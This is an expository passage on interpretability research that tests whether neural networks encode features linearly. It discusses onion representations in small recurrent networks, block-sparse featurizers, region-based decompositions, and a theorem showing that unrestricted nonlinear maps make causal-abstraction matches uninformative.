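In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an encoding that departs further from the hypothesis. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 30. The smallest networks stored each token as a vector that had the same direction at every position, and used the vector's length to record the position.

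Suppose token a has the direction (1, 0), token b has (0, 1), and each new token enters at a tenth of the previous size. The sequence "aba" becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 0.01·(1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The larger coordinate shows that the first token is a. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second token is b. Subtracting (0, 0.1) then leaves (0.01, 0), so the third is a. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

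We can't read the second token directly with a weighted sum. If it is a, the first coordinate of the full vector is 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11. If it is b, the coordinate is 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01. The two groups of values alternate in order of size, so no threshold separates them. The second coordinate is always 1.11 minus the first, so including it in the sum doesn't help.

To find out which code each network used, the researchers tried to replace tokens in the stored sequence. One method assigned a separate subspace to each position, and another assigned one to each pair of neighboring tokens. The onion method subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, scaled for the position. The table gives the share of successful replacements:

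| Size of the running vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Nine positions and 30 tokens make 270 combinations. A linear code would need a direction for each, which is a lot to fit into 48 or 64 dimensions, while an onion representation needs only 30 directions, one per token. Larger networks have room for linear codes and use them.

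The onion method also works on those larger networks, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The evidence for onion codes in the small networks depends on the alternatives failing. Probes that tried to read the whole sequence at once, including nonlinear ones, also failed on the small networks, while probes that peeled off one token at a time succeeded.

The contributions in an onion representation still add up, but the length of a vector no longer measures the intensity of a feature. Olah had written that if representations turned out not to be linear in his sense, "it's back to the drawing board". This example differs greatly from a language model, though, because an onion representation only suits a network that recalls items in order, and Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers.

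Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that no pretrained language model was known to have a nonlinear variable that plays a causal role. The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists several candidates. In Llama 3 8B and two other models, the numbers used in addition lie on a spiral, as do the chemical elements in Llama 3 70B. A spiral can fit into a subspace of a few dimensions, so it is evidence against features being single directions but is compatible with Olah's version. GPT-2 Large and the image model DINOv2 reportedly encode some features by how close an activation is to certain central points, which is a more serious departure from linearity. It is unclear from the survey whether either model uses this encoding to produce its output.

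### Blocks of directions

If some features span several dimensions, a dictionary of single directions will split each of those features across several entries. A sparse autoencoder can only add directions in positive amounts, so it needs at least three to cover the plane that contains the weekday circle, and it often learns many more.

Researchers at Goodfire have developed an alternative called the block-sparse featurizer. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe a dictionary whose entries are small subspaces:

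reconstruction = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + D₃z₃ + …

Each D is a matrix whose columns span one subspace, and each z is a vector of coordinates, possibly negative, within that subspace. In the simplest version, the featurizer keeps a fixed number of blocks with the longest z and sets the others to zero. A single two-column block can represent any point on the weekday circle.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) first tested its block-sparse featurizers on artificial activations made by adding up points from known shapes. It reports that the featurizers recovered shapes such as circles and spheres, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder shattered or collapsed them. The test favored the new method because the researchers built the data from the structure it assumes.

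They then applied it to DINOv3 and to the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. One block in DINOv3 represents arches, and different places in its subspace correspond to different parts of an arch. In Stable Diffusion XL, moving through a "pretzel" block produces pretzels with different twists. Blocks in DINOv3 could use up to 16 dimensions, but most concepts took two to four, and blocks rarely used more than about four. The method also gave a shorter total description of DINOv3's activations than sparse autoencoders did.

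Among InceptionV1's curve detectors, single neurons and autoencoder features each respond to a limited range of angles, whereas one block follows a curve through a full rotation. That block also has coordinates that repeat every 180 degrees, which explains why some of the network's neurons respond to two opposite orientations.

Researchers still have to choose the block size. *Structuring Sparsity* reports that larger blocks always improve the reconstruction, so researchers can't use the error to find the right size. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) proposes blocks of different sizes. In the simplest version of the method, rotating the coordinates inside a block also changes nothing, so a researcher has to interpret the subspace as a whole. Fel and colleagues doubt that block sparsity is the right assumption for every kind of model.

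### Regions with local directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions instead. Each region has a center μ and ten directions of its own, the columns of a matrix W:

activation ≈ μ + Wz

The method, a mixture of factor analyzers, models each region of activations as a Gaussian distribution. The region's center describes the general topic, and z describes how an activation differs from that center. In Llama 3.1 8B, one region covers film and fiction genres, and its directions separate fantasy from television series and detective stories. The researchers trained versions with up to 32,000 regions on 100 million activations.

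They compared the result with public sparse autoencoders by measuring the length-weighted share of each reconstruction that came from interpretable parts. The share was 0.96 for the regions and 0.29 for the autoencoders. This comparison is hard to interpret because interpretability was judged differently in each case. Annotators judged the offsets within a region by comparing an activation with its nearest neighbors, while a language model judged the autoencoders by checking whether an automatic description fitted the text.

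A test of interventions is more informative. It asks whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds one fact and change only that. The table shows the accuracy for Gemma 2 2B, including distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labeled examples to find a linear subspace for the fact:

| What the researchers changed | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a place | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
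| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Position of the right answer | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |

The regions beat the autoencoders every time, and also on Llama 3.1 8B. But a linear subspace did even better in three of the four rows, so these results are not evidence that the model's own encoding is nonlinear. In steering experiments, pushing activations towards a region's center usually worked better than adding an autoencoder direction, though prompting the model worked better than either.

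Regions also have a problem that a reader found in the polytope lens. Two photos that share only sunshine may fall into different regions, each with its own direction for sunshine. *Structuring Sparsity* tested the published form of this method on shapes added together, and it failed as the autoencoder did. It recovered the shapes well only after the researchers built block sparsity into it.

### What happens without any restriction

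Each of these methods limits how activations can relate to features. Causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, doesn't require such a limit.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network for a task with four input bits. An algorithm for this task checks whether the first two bits are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether these two results agree. The network's first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are both 0 exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal, and does the same for the other pair. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), only the first pair is equal, so the results disagree. If we replace the first two hidden values with those from the input (1, 0, 0, 1), both pairs count as unequal, so according to the algorithm, the output should switch to "agree".

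Researchers call this an interchange intervention and measure how often the network's output matches the prediction. When a variable is spread over many neurons, they first apply an invertible map to the activation vector, swap some coordinates of the result, and map it back. DAS allows only linear maps that preserve lengths and angles.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They make five assumptions:

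1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activation vector in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly. Roughly, the second assumption means that the input can be recovered from the activation vector, so the map can compute the algorithm's variables itself. The third means that, after a swap, the map can produce an activation vector that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. A perfect match is therefore no evidence of how the network works.

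The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records the order in which the names appear. The match was 100% when the map was a neural network, even for models with random weights, which can't do the task and therefore violate the fifth assumption.

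For the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map matched almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely. This suggests that linear maps depend more on what the model has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn part of the task themselves.

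The researchers describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Their trained maps worked on new sentences but failed on names that hadn't appeared in training. They note that the second and third assumptions don't hold in every network.

### Choosing a limit

We therefore have to restrict the map, or we learn nothing about the network from a successful match. Linearity is a reasonable restriction because the next layer also begins by applying a matrix, and because a linear map can compute little of the algorithm itself. But a linear probe can still mislead us by amplifying an interaction that no later layer uses, as in the earlier XOR example.

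The linear representation hypothesis also has stronger and weaker versions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) distinguishes them by which representations they treat as equivalent. If neurons are the parts, reordering them gives an equivalent representation, but mixing them does not. In the residual stream, rotated representations are functionally equivalent. Allowing every invertible function would make almost all representations equivalent, as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

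Researchers could limit a map in ways other than requiring it to be linear. They could require it to work on names or topics that weren't used to fit it, check that it fails on a network with random weights, or report how much accuracy they gain as it becomes more complex. A nonlinear map can be simple enough to be informative. The onion map, for example, has one vector per token and a short formula for the scale at each position, and it explained most of the behavior of small networks in which a search for subspaces had found almost nothing.
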